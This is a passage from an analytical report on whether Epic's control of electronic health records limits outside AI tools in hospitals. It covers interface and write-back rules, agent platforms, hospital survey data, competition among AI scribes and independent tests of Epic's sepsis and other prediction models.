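The vendor has the most discretion over write-back, because the core federal requirement covers only reading. Epic does let outside software change records in some ways. For example, a function in its *Web Services* can create a new patient record when a search finds no match. Developers have to email Epic to have some of these functions added to their application. Epic has legitimate reasons to be careful. Its terms hold developers responsible for harms that include saving data to patient records incorrectly, inappropriately prescribing narcotics and wiping out a balance that a patient owes.

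A vendor can also control outside tools through placement, since it decides where in its software they may appear, how many clicks they take and which moments can trigger a card. The hospital decides which of these options to use and who sees the result. Hospitals are often stricter than the vendor, because staff who see too many alerts start ignoring them. Still, tools that don't connect at all do badly. In 2025 Doximity, a professional network for doctors, launched a free AI scribe, and Wachter thinks its lack of EHR integration limited its appeal.

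Epic also runs Showroom, a catalogue where hospitals look for outside products. Any product with at least one live connection can have a basic listing for $500 a year, and Epic does not endorse or certify what it lists. Epic offers a higher designation, called Toolbox, only in categories it chooses. A Toolbox developer gets a dedicated Epic technical contact, a fuller test system and a licence agreement that speeds up contracting. A start-up in a category without a Toolbox can still connect, but without this help.

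### Running the tool and keeping it connected

The start-up's model runs on servers that the start-up or the hospital pays for, while Epic's model comes with software the hospital already operates.

The hospital's agreement with Epic matters more here than the developer's. The published version dates from September 2020, and Epic's 2025 developer terms still refer to it. Under this agreement, the hospital pays Epic a subscription for APIs that are free to the developer. It owes the fee for the core FHIR interfaces even if it doesn't use them. Internal, non-commercial use of the other public APIs is exempt from fees, so a hospital that writes its own sepsis model would probably pay less to connect it than a hospital that buys one.

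Epic must give 12 months' notice before it raises these rates and 90 days' notice of other important changes to the agreement. It also promises reasonable efforts not to disrupt the core interfaces. It may change, suspend or withdraw other public APIs at its discretion, with or without notice. A sepsis tool that reads only laboratory results and vital signs therefore has fairly secure access, while one that needs something less standard depends more on Epic's goodwill.

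For each outside tool, a hospital must retest after updates, prepare for the tool or the interface becoming unavailable, and defend Epic against third-party claims arising from the tool's use. Apart from that duty to defend Epic, each side's total liability is capped at $7,000 or a year's API fees, whichever is greater. Terms like these are common in software contracts, and Epic can fairly point out that it didn't write the start-up's model. But a cautious hospital lawyer would notice that each outside tool adds to the hospital's duties.

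### Epic's assistants and Agent Factory

Epic has organised its generative AI around three assistants, announced in August 2025. Emmie answers patients' questions about things like laboratory results in MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Art helps clinicians, for instance by drafting notes and writing draft replies to patients' messages, which nurses then edit and send. Penny works on billing and payment. Advisory Board (2025) quotes Faulkner as saying that Epic had "somewhere between 160 and 200 AI projects" under way at the time.

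Agent Factory, the agent-building platform that Epic previewed in March 2026, requires no coding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, a hospital can use one of about 120 ready-made features unchanged, adapt one, or build an agent from scratch. For adapting a feature, Faulkner gave the example of adding a visitor guide to Emmie so that it could help patients find parking. The larger ambition, according to MedCity News (2026), is to let a hospital redesign a whole process that spans scheduling, referrals and the patient portal. Advocate Health and ECU Health were among the first to deploy agents built this way, using them for administrative tasks, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

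Agent Factory lets hospitals build agents that Epic hasn't thought of, so they depend less on Epic for new tools. But it also makes them more dependent on Epic's platform, because agents built there would be hard to move to a different records system.

### Calling out and coming in

When Agent Factory first appeared, Wachter was unsure whether it would help hospitals test and integrate third-party tools. Epic partly answered this in October 2026 with Connectors, which Landi says lets developers link their applications to Emmie, Art, Penny and the agents that hospitals build themselves. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Showroom starting in March 2027, according to Epic's developer conference recap.

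Connectors carry requests from the records system to outside tools. Suppose a doctor asks Art, Epic's assistant, whether a patient is at risk of sepsis. Art sends a request to a start-up's server, receives a score and includes it in its answer. The start-up's model now contributes to the patient's care, but Art talks to the doctor, combines the score with other information and phrases the result. If the hospital later replaces the start-up's model, the doctor may not notice.

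The roles reverse when an outside agent acts in the record. The start-up's agent monitors the patient, determines that a blood test is overdue, and calls a function in Epic's software to order it. The doctor deals with the start-up's agent, while the EHR supplies data and carries out orders. This is more valuable to the start-up and more threatening to Epic, because a hospital that works mainly through an outside agent may care less about which records system it uses.

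Both directions can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server that lists the functions they can call. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's third-party relations, said in November 2026 that Epic would build incoming MCP connections at the same time as outgoing ones. She did not say in which month the incoming connections would be released or what functions they would offer. If those functions let an agent read a chart but not place an order, the start-up would be in roughly the same position as without write-back.

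Outside agents can already connect to health records without MCP. Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that in November 2026 Amazon made agents available that manage appointments and handle prescription refills, with a link to Epic and to Redox, a company that connects other firms' software to health records. Agents that operate the EHR through its screen may have more difficulty, because Epic's developer terms allow direct access to its software only with the approval of both the hospital and Epic. The clause seems to be meant for human developers who want to build or support a product, but a strict reading would also cover an agent that logs in. If Epic enforced it that way, it could block the main way to bypass its own interfaces.

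Oracle Health works in a similar way. It publishes FHIR interfaces for Millennium, the records system it acquired with Cerner, and sells a Clinical AI Agent that drafts notes. Because Oracle also has to support the core federal data and the SMART launch, the start-up could reuse much of the code it wrote for Epic, but not the parts built on Epic's private APIs, Clarity or Toolbox. Building on one vendor's own tools gives a start-up a better product on that vendor's system but makes it more expensive to move to another.

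The table compares the start-up's path with the built-in tool's. The fourth column lists what a vendor in Epic's position could do, though for several entries there is no evidence that Epic has done it to harm a rival.

| Step | Vendor decides | Hospital decides | How the vendor could hold back a third-party tool | The same step for a built-in tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the contract | Price and announcement date of its own tools | Which tool to buy | Announce a rival tool early; bundle it at no extra cost | Often part of an existing contract |
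| Registration | Terms of use; what client IDs require | Whether to load the application | Change the terms; learn rivals' plans from their requests | None needed |
| Testing | Sandbox contents; price of support | Whether to allow tests in its own test system | Offer thin test data; answer slowly | Vendor tests on its own full system |
| Reading data | Which functions are public, private or metered | Which data to release; how to map flowsheets | Leave out useful fields; charge per call | Direct access to the record |
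| Reaching the screen | Where outside tools can appear and what triggers them | Which alerts to switch on, and for whom | Allow only awkward placements; limit Toolbox categories | Vendor designs the screen around the tool |
| Write-back | Which entries and orders outside software can make | Whether to permit them | Allow reading but not writing | Can write wherever the vendor builds it to |
| Running and updating | Interface changes; subscription rates | Hosting; retesting after updates | Withdraw a non-core API; raise fees | Updates arrive with the records software |
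| Outside agents | Functions open to incoming agents; approval of direct access | Which agents to connect | Release incoming access late or with few functions; refuse screen access | Agents run inside the vendor's platform |

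## Do hospitals end up using the records vendor's AI?

If Epic used its power to hold back outside tools, its customers should end up with mostly Epic's AI. In its 2025 survey on hospital information technology, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked hospitals which AI tools they used and who had developed them. Among hospitals with any AI, 75% had some from their records vendor and 88% had some from another company. So records vendors haven't displaced other developers overall, but the results differ for Epic's customers and for tasks done inside the record.

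### The 2025 survey

The AHA sent its questionnaire to hospital chief executives between April and October 2025 and asked them to have the person who knew most about the hospital's IT fill it in. About 55% of nonfederal acute care hospitals responded. Richwine and colleagues analysed the 2,203 hospitals that answered the AI questions and had complete background data, and gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond.

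They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. (One sentence in their article gives 66% for predictive AI, but that matches the share of hospitals that used both kinds.) The two most common uses were ambient scribes, at 73% of hospitals, and predicting the course of inpatients' illnesses, which includes sepsis warnings, at 70%.

Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had some from their records vendor, 68% had some from a third party and 55% had developed some themselves. For generative AI, 61% had some from their records vendor, 85% had some from a third party and 29% had developed their own. Respondents could choose more than one source. "Self-developed" is a loose category, and Richwine and colleagues think it mostly means adapting commercial models, for instance by writing prompts for them.

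The survey may undercount third-party tools, because departments often buy AI themselves and the one person who answers for the whole hospital may leave some of it out. Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026), a survey of 112 senior executives at health systems that use Epic, found that 52% gave department leaders full autonomy over purchases.

### Do Epic's customers use fewer outside tools?

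Richwine and colleagues also compared hospitals that use Epic, about 53% of the weighted sample, with hospitals on all other systems. Epic's customers tend to be larger and are probably richer, so the researchers used a regression to control for hospital size, location, ownership, finances, health system membership and a few other characteristics. The table gives the remaining difference between Epic and other hospitals in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It covers only hospitals that already use the type of AI in question.

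| Where the AI came from | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records vendor | +38.6 (32.9 to 44.3) | +42.2 (36.3 to 48.2) |
| Third party | −4.3 (−9.9 to 1.2) | +0.3 (−3.9 to 4.5) |
| Self-developed | −1.2 (−7.3 to 4.9) | −1.7 (−7.3 to 4.0) |

Epic's customers were far more likely than other hospitals to use their records vendor's AI, but about as likely to use AI from someone else. This suggests that they mostly add Epic's tools to the ones they get elsewhere.

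The comparison probably understates how much outside AI Epic's customers use, because it leaves out hospitals with no AI. After the same adjustments, Epic hospitals were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 20 points more likely to use generative AI. Combining these results gives a rough estimate that 74% of all Epic hospitals used third-party generative AI in 2025, compared with 56% of other hospitals. For third-party predictive AI, the estimates are 52% and 41%.

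This is decent but limited evidence against the strongest version of the chokepoint claim. The interval for third-party predictive AI runs from a 10-point deficit to a 1-point surplus, so some displacement is possible. The survey also records only whether a hospital uses any third-party AI, so the regression would miss cases where Epic's tools had replaced all but one of a hospital's outside tools.

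Part of the 40-point gap reflects how many AI tools Epic has built, because a hospital can't use many if its vendor offers few. Building more tools is a normal way to win customers.

More profitable hospitals also seem to depend somewhat less on the vendor for AI. Among hospitals with AI, those in the top fifth by operating margin were about 7 percentage points less likely than the rest to use vendor-made AI, whether predictive or generative. They were 15 points more likely to have developed their own predictive AI and 9 points more likely to have developed their own generative AI. Members of multi-hospital systems were 43 points more likely than independent hospitals to have their own predictive models. If Epic has leverage over AI, it would probably affect small independent hospitals most, because they have the fewest alternatives.

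### Differences between tasks

Where hospitals get their AI varies a lot by task. Among hospitals that use AI to write patient-portal messages, 77% rely only on their records vendor, as do 67% of those that use it to write discharge summaries. But 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot use only other sources, as do 73% of those that use AI to help interpret medical images.

Richwine and colleagues think the difference depends on how closely a task is tied to the EHR. A draft reply to a patient has to appear next to the patient's message in the portal's inbox, which the vendor usually built. A chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours can sit on the hospital's website, and an imaging model works mainly from the scan. Executives in the Redesign Health survey saw the market similarly. When they picked the four areas where a new start-up had the best chance, 44% included imaging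 and only 4% included interoperability.

Vendors obstructing outside tools could produce this pattern, since those tools do worst where they most need the vendor's cooperation. But it could also arise if vendors gave everyone equal access, because the company that built the inbox can add a drafting tool to it more easily than an outsider can. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

*Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) uses the same 2025 survey to count the tasks for which a hospital used tools both from its records vendor and from another source. The average was 1.21 out of seven predictive tasks and 0.54 out of eight generative tasks. Hospitals that use generative AI use it for about four of the eight tasks on average, according to Richwine and colleagues. The two generative AI averages cover slightly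 different groups of hospitals, but for most generative tasks, hospitals clearly use tools from either their records vendor or other sources, not both.

The regression should be read differently because hospitals that use both vendor and outside AI mostly use them for different tasks. So when Epic releases a tool for a task that an outside company's tool already does, the hospital will probably choose one of them. Neither study tested whether Epic's customers use outside tools for fewer tasks than other hospitals do, which would be the more useful comparison.

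Chen and Yan mainly tested whether hospitals in concentrated markets use AI differently. They expected hospitals that face little competition to use it less, but mostly found no relationship. Hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI both inside and outside the EHR (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 13.2), but no more likely to use generative AI overall. Hospitals in moderately concentrated markets used generative AI from both inside and outside the EHR for 0.2 fewer tasks. Chen and Yan did not adjust for multiple tests, so either result could be due to chance.

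The study measured concentration among hospitals, not records vendors, so its results offer little evidence about Epic. Chen and Yan calculated the HHI from each hospital's share of inpatient admissions in its region. In a city with ten equal-sized rival hospitals, all on Epic, the HHI would be 1,000 for hospitals, near the bottom of the scale, and 10,000 for records vendors. The study also did not adjust for which vendor a hospital used.

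### Is the vendors' share growing?

The AHA also asked about AI in 2023 and 2024, so its results should show whether records vendors are gaining ground. Paige Nong and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Health Affairs* in 2025, and Wachter cites them for the figure that 79% of hospitals with AI used tools from their records vendor. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed 2,174 hospitals from the 2024 survey and found that the figure was 78% for predictive AI. Taken at face value, the vendors' share fell from 79% to 78% to 74% over three years.

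The surveys are too different to support that conclusion. The first three rows of the table below give the published figures for 2024 and 2025. The last two rows give shares of all hospitals, calculated by multiplying those figures.

| Predictive AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with any | 76% | 69% |
| Of these, some from the records vendor | 78% | 74% |
| Of these, some from a third party | 51% | 68% |
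| All hospitals, some from the records vendor | 60% | 51% |
| All hospitals, some from a third party | 39% | 47% |

A change in the survey questions is a likelier explanation for the drop than one in eleven American hospitals giving up its vendor's predictive models in a year when AI use was growing quickly. In 2024 the AHA asked directly only about models integrated with the EHR, and Everson and colleagues inferred the use of other models from hospitals' answers about particular tasks. In 2025 the AHA asked separately about models outside the EHR, which may also have reminded respondents of third-party tools they had left out before.

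The rise in third-party use may be real, since it appears in both versions of the figure, but some of it could come from the new question. So we can safely say only that the surveys show no sign that vendors' share of predictive AI grew between 2023 and 2025.

For generative AI there is no trend in sources at all, because the 2024 study reported them only for predictive AI. Adoption is easier to compare. The share of hospitals with generative AI integrated into the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. (The 77% figure for 2025 includes tools outside the EHR, so it shouldn't be set against the 2024 number.)

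In 2024, about 49% of Epic's customers had integrated generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle Health's and 14% of MEDITECH's. After adjusting for other characteristics, Everson and colleagues found that Epic hospitals were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle Health hospitals to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

### The "good enough" argument

In a 2026 article in *JAMA*, Julia Adler-Milstein, Sara Murray and Robert Wachter argue that Epic's position is likely to stifle investment and innovation in health AI, and they propose policies to make outside tools easier to integrate. In an accompanying essay, Wachter argues that a hospital using Epic first checks whether Epic has a tool for the job. If that tool is good enough, the hospital takes it even when a better one exists, because an outside tool brings extra work, another contract and the risk that its maker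 goes bankrupt. An outside tool therefore has to be better by enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Investors know this, so they fund fewer attempts, and hospitals eventually have fewer good alternatives to Epic's tools.

The first half of this argument has good support. In the Redesign Health survey, 71% of executives called their organisation "Epic-first" and none preferred outside vendors by default. Asked why they had picked Epic over outside products, 48% chose a "good enough" answer and 50% cited the difficulty of deploying another vendor's product. Most also held outside vendors to a higher standard than Epic, with 49% wanting a significantly higher return or better outcomes and 29% wanting somewhat more, while 18% applied the same criteria to both.

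Redesign Health wrote the report for founders and investors in health start-ups, so it had a reason to look for opportunities for them. That makes its findings in Epic's favour fairly credible. The sample is less reassuring, because just over half of the respondents came from for-profit systems, while for-profit hospitals make up 13% of the AHA sample.

The second half of the argument, that hospitals are passing over better tools, has much weaker support. Wachter cites a systematic review in which none of Epic's clinical prediction tools scored above 0.79 on a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). He calls this fair but not excellent. He also says that comparable data on start-ups' tools are hard to find, but that it is "logical to assume" a specialised company would do better. That may be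 true, but a start-up with access to less of the record could easily do worse. Until someone tests rival tools on the same patients, nobody knows how many hospitals are choosing Epic's tools over slightly better ones and how many are choosing them over worse ones.

The 79% figure counts all hospitals that used their vendor's AI, including those that also bought from others, because hospitals could name several sources. It doesn't measure how often they chose the vendor's tool over a rival's. Wachter also reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers use at least one of its AI tools, but this is a low bar because Epic offers more than 100.

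Wachter advises Notable, Commure and Arbiter. Commure matters most here because Axios reports that its main backer, General Catalyst, is positioning it as a major records vendor. Wachter discloses all three roles and also praises Epic warmly, so these ties are a reason to check his evidence rather than dismiss it.

Hospitals don't always use the AI that Epic offers. Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* that a health system in Savannah, Georgia, has left 50 of Epic's AI features off for now and plans to introduce them gradually, with clinical oversight. Hospitals may also be getting less willing to wait for their records vendor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress*, a survey by Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, found that only 22% of organisations would wait 18 months for a feature from their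 records vendor, down from 52% in 2025. Another 40% would buy from a third party now. But the question described an outside tool that would be running in three months with a guaranteed return on investment, which no start-up can really promise.

The two surveys can be reconciled if hospitals prefer Epic's tool when one exists but won't wait for it. Outside companies would then do well in the months or years before Epic enters a category, but it is unclear what happens to them afterwards.

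Pressure to cut the number of suppliers may make it harder for start-ups to sell AI to hospitals. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes Epic's AI as an alternative to adding another vendor. Michael Hasselberg, the chief transformation and digital officer at Nebraska Medicine, told Axios that many health systems are trimming their outside vendors because it has never been easier for hospitals with their own data scientists to build AI tools themselves. A start-up that loses a contract may therefore have lost it to a hospital's own tools rather than to Epic.

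### AI scribes as a test

Ambient scribes are the best available test, because outside companies built a large business among Epic's customers before Epic entered the market.

Epic at first left AI scribes to partners, connecting its software to products from Abridge and Microsoft. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, measured adoption in June 2025, using Epic's information on which health systems had installed the 12 ambient products in its Showroom catalogue. Of 2,784 hospitals on Epic, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted at least one. Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations. The 62.6% is probably a little high, because Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had started installing a scribe.

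Two months later, Epic announced its own AI scribe, AI Charting. According to KLAS (2025), Epic developed it with Microsoft, so Microsoft helped build a competitor to its own product. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* reports that AI Charting went live on 4 February 2026.

Hospitals finished answering the 2025 AHA survey by October 2025, four months before Epic's scribe was available. The survey found that Epic's customers use as much third-party generative AI as other hospitals, but at that time Epic had nothing to sell in the most popular category. The 2026 survey should be more informative.

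If the "good enough" argument is right, AI Charting should take a large share from Abridge and Microsoft even if their notes are better. Sara Murray, chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, and a co-author of the *JAMA* article, expects something like this. She told Wachter that as differences in performance narrow, "pricing and EHR integration will likely drive decision-making." Epic has an advantage on both. But a hospital whose doctors already like their scribe has to retrain them if it switches, and may have to wait for a contract to run out.

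Some executives see room for start-ups to compete with Epic, especially in scribes and other AI for clinicians, which 48% chose in the Redesign Health survey as the area where start-ups could best compete, more than chose any other. Redesign Health suspects that this is partly because hospitals had already tried or bought scribes before Epic's announcement. Most of the survey also took place before Epic released AI Charting, so few respondents can have used it.

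Nobody seems to have published market shares for scribes among Epic's customers since February 2026. The closest thing is a KLAS ranking from the end of 2025, summarised by HIT Consultant (2025), in which Microsoft led in ambient speech, followed closely by Abridge and Oracle Health. Oracle Health's place shows that a records vendor's own scribe can compete with the specialists. But customers rate its main records system among the lowest, so its reputation presumably doesn't explain the scribe's ranking.

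Most of what has come out since then is announcements. Pennic (2026) reports in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* that a Florida health system adopted Epic's ambient tool for hospital nurses in July 2026, the first in the state to do so. Epic's competitor Abridge was working with more than 300 health systems in August, six months after AI Charting came out, according to Pennic (2026) in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*. In September, Abridge won a place on a $775.7 million Department of Veterans Affairs contract, which Pennic (2026) describes in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* as covering both the department's older VistA system and the newer federal EHR.

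Abridge has clearly not collapsed, and a sudden mass loss of customers would have been visible by now. But we can't tell from the total of 300 health systems how many use Epic, are also trying AI Charting, or will renew. The veterans' contract is good for Abridge's revenue, but it isn't evidence about competition with Epic, because neither of the records systems it covers is Epic's.

Even a large shift to AI Charting wouldn't by itself show leverage, since hospitals might switch because it is cheaper or because they like having one supplier. Showing leverage would take evidence of how Epic treated its own scribe and its partners' scribes on interfaces, fees and support.

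Scribe companies are also trying to expand beyond drafting notes. TechTarget describes how tools like Suki could help drug companies find patients for clinical trials. In August 2026, Abridge gave all its partner health systems access to an agent that uses the patient's chart to support clinical decisions. This expansion makes commercial sense if drafting notes is becoming a commodity. But the agent needs the patient's record, whereas Abridge's scribe relies mainly on a microphone, so Epic has far more control over how well the agent works.

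## Who can evaluate the AI, and with whose data?

A hospital that uses Epic's tool can't know whether another is better unless somebody tests both on real patients. The test needs each model's scores, the patients' later outcomes, and a record of the model version and inputs that produced each score. Other hospitals can learn from the results only if the tester is free to publish them.

### Who holds what

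A hospital can hold much of the data needed to evaluate an AI tool built into its records system. In 2024, Mass General Brigham in Boston tested Epic's current sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. The model scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, but clinicians were not shown the scores (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The scores went into the record, and the researchers extracted them from the data warehouse along with laboratory results and vital signs. Epic had set the model's structure and inputs, and it makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers.

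| What a test needs | Built-in tool | Third-party tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design, inputs and version | Vendor holds them; customers can read its documentation | Outside developer holds them |
| The model's outputs | Usually in the hospital's record | Often on the developer's servers, unless the tool has write-back |
| Patient outcomes | Hospital holds them | Hospital holds them; the developer needs its permission |
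| Permission to publish | Hospital decides, within its contract with the vendor | Hospital decides, within its contract with the developer |

A hospital may find a built-in tool easier to test than a third-party one, because the scores and outcomes are already in the same database. But a rival developer, or a university whose hospital uses another records system, would struggle to run Epic's model at all, so independent tests depend on Epic's customers.

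### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ), and hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in 2021. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays at their own institution, dating from December 2018 to October 2019 according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

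The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the alert threshold in the Michigan study. By those figures, about 66 patients per 1,000 stays had sepsis. The model caught 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 patients who didn't have sepsis, so only one flagged patient in eight had it.

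Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. The two sides had measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning that relies on the order may come too late to help.

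In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these problems and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. Andrew Wong of Michigan was the first author of both this study and the 2021 one, so the good result is hard to attribute to bias toward Epic.

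At Michigan, the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the old model in 2021, and both wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, as the new model can't give reliable scores in the first hour until a blood count comes back. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42%. Many of the excluded cases would have been hard for any tool to catch, since the patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour.

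False alarms are still common. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues note that other sepsis models have the same problem, and that the new model's overall performance was generally lower than the published results of specialised models such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch. This is only weak support for Wachter's guess that specialists do better, because the published results come from other hospitals and patients.

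A tester's choices can affect measured performance as much as the model does. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With the definition that gave 0.89 for all patients, the AUC was only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. Most of the hospital visits in the study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and giving those patients low scores raises a model's AUC. The 0.14 drop is about as large as the gap between Michigan's result for the first version and the bottom of Epic's range. So a vendor can honestly publish a figure much higher than a hospital will see on its wards.

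Independent testing took years for both versions of the model. The test at four health systems came out more than three years after Epic released the second version, and all four had retrained the model first, so it gives no evidence about hospitals that skip retraining. Hospitals were also slow to act on criticism of the old model. Outsiders know the adoption figures only because Epic chose to share them with Wong and colleagues. Epic reported that by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, the new model was live at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

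### Epic's other predictive models

Patel and colleagues, most of whom work at Northwell Health in New York, searched for published independent tests of Epic's predictive tools from January 2018 to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and could pool the results for five tools.

| Tool | Studies | Patients or stays | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) | Epic's own figure |
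|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care transfer or death) | 7 | 542,983 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 922,754 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 217,885 | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 93,863 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.77 |

The finding Wachter cites, that no tool scored above 0.79, applies only to these five tools. Two others, with one study each, scored higher. A model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed scored 0.84, and one that predicts death in intensive care scored 0.89, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90.

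Epic's figures were close to the independent results for deterioration and readmission, but much higher for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments. Some of the end-of-life gap arises because two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, and it is harder to rank patients by their risk of dying when all of them are seriously ill. Those two studies found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, which covered 215,731 older adults, found 0.82.

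The variation between hospitals matters more than the average. In one study of the first version of the sepsis model, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network. Those nine hospitals supply most of the data behind the pooled figure of 0.65, and the remaining two results come from Michigan. A hospital could learn from the review that the first version usually performed poorly, but not how poorly it would perform on its own patients.

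Patel and colleagues suspect that their averages are too high, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. The averages could also be too low, since a study that finds fault with a popular model gets noticed easily.

Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that the call for local testing matches its own advice to customers. The reply is fair, and the new sepsis model's results support it. But the review found only one published study of any second-generation model. That study covered sepsis, as did the test at four health systems, which was published a month before the review.

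### Which hospitals test their AI

Since performance varies so much, each hospital needs its own test. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, among hospitals using predictive AI, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data, 52.9% had tested them for bias, and 53.3% monitored them after deployment. Just under half did all three, and 32.6% did none of them for most of their models.

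*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same AHA survey and reported somewhat higher figures for 2024: 70.7% for accuracy, 56.9% for bias and 58.1% for monitoring. The gap is probably because the two groups chose and weighted their samples differently. In the paper's analysis of the 2023 survey, 62.6% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 45% for bias, so testing seems to be spreading.

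Hospitals reported all these numbers themselves, and the survey doesn't show how good the tests were. A "tested" model could be one that a research team studied for six months or one whose results somebody looked over in an afternoon.

Independent hospitals tested less than members of health systems in 2023, and testing is hardest for them. Epic recommends retraining the second sepsis model on at least 35,000 visits. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months, so one hospital of that size would need nearly three years to collect enough. It would also see very few cases, since the two hospitals together had only 102 patients with sepsis in that time. A hospital in a large system can use data from the system's other hospitals, but an independent one would have to rely on the vendor's figures or find partners.

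According to Huang and colleagues, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive AI rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. So many hospitals are unlikely to have lost this information within a year, so part of the rise may come from different people filling in the form. Still, a hospital that can't name a model's developer probably can't say which version it is running.

Hospitals that test their predictive models more thoroughly also seem to adopt generative AI more slowly. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of the hospitals that did all three kinds of testing on their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that did only one. Among hospitals that did none, 28% used it, probably because they had fewer resources for AI of any kind.

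Generative AI is harder to test than predictive AI. A patient's later diagnosis shows whether a sepsis warning was right, but nothing in the record shows whether a note drafted by an AI scribe left out something the patient said. Checking that requires comparing the note with the recording, which the scribe company usually holds. The records vendor therefore has less control over testing AI scribes than their developer does, unless they are the same company.

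### Cosmos and Epic's testing software

Epic also has Cosmos, a research resource that no single hospital can match. It pools patient records, with identifying details removed, from health systems that use Epic and agree to contribute. Researchers at those health systems can study the pooled data, but they do so in an environment that Epic runs.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained a family of models on the histories of 118 million patients in Cosmos for their 2025 preprint, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. The models treat a record as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. A hospital could use one such model for many predictions, where today it uses a separate model for each. In 2026 Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic was bringing predictions based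 on Cosmos into its software.

These models are harder to check than the sepsis model was. A hospital that contributed its records can't fairly test the model on those records, because the model may have learned from them. It would have to test on patients it treated after the training data ended, or Epic would have to keep some hospitals out of the training data and say which ones. An outside developer also couldn't easily build a comparable model to measure Epic's against, because that would take data on a similar scale.

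Epic's Cosmos database could make some checks much easier. A researcher could test a model on patients from hundreds of hospitals without persuading each one to extract its data. This would quickly show whether the model fails in particular settings, such as small rural hospitals. But Epic would run the platform used to test its own products, and could decide which questions researchers were allowed to ask.

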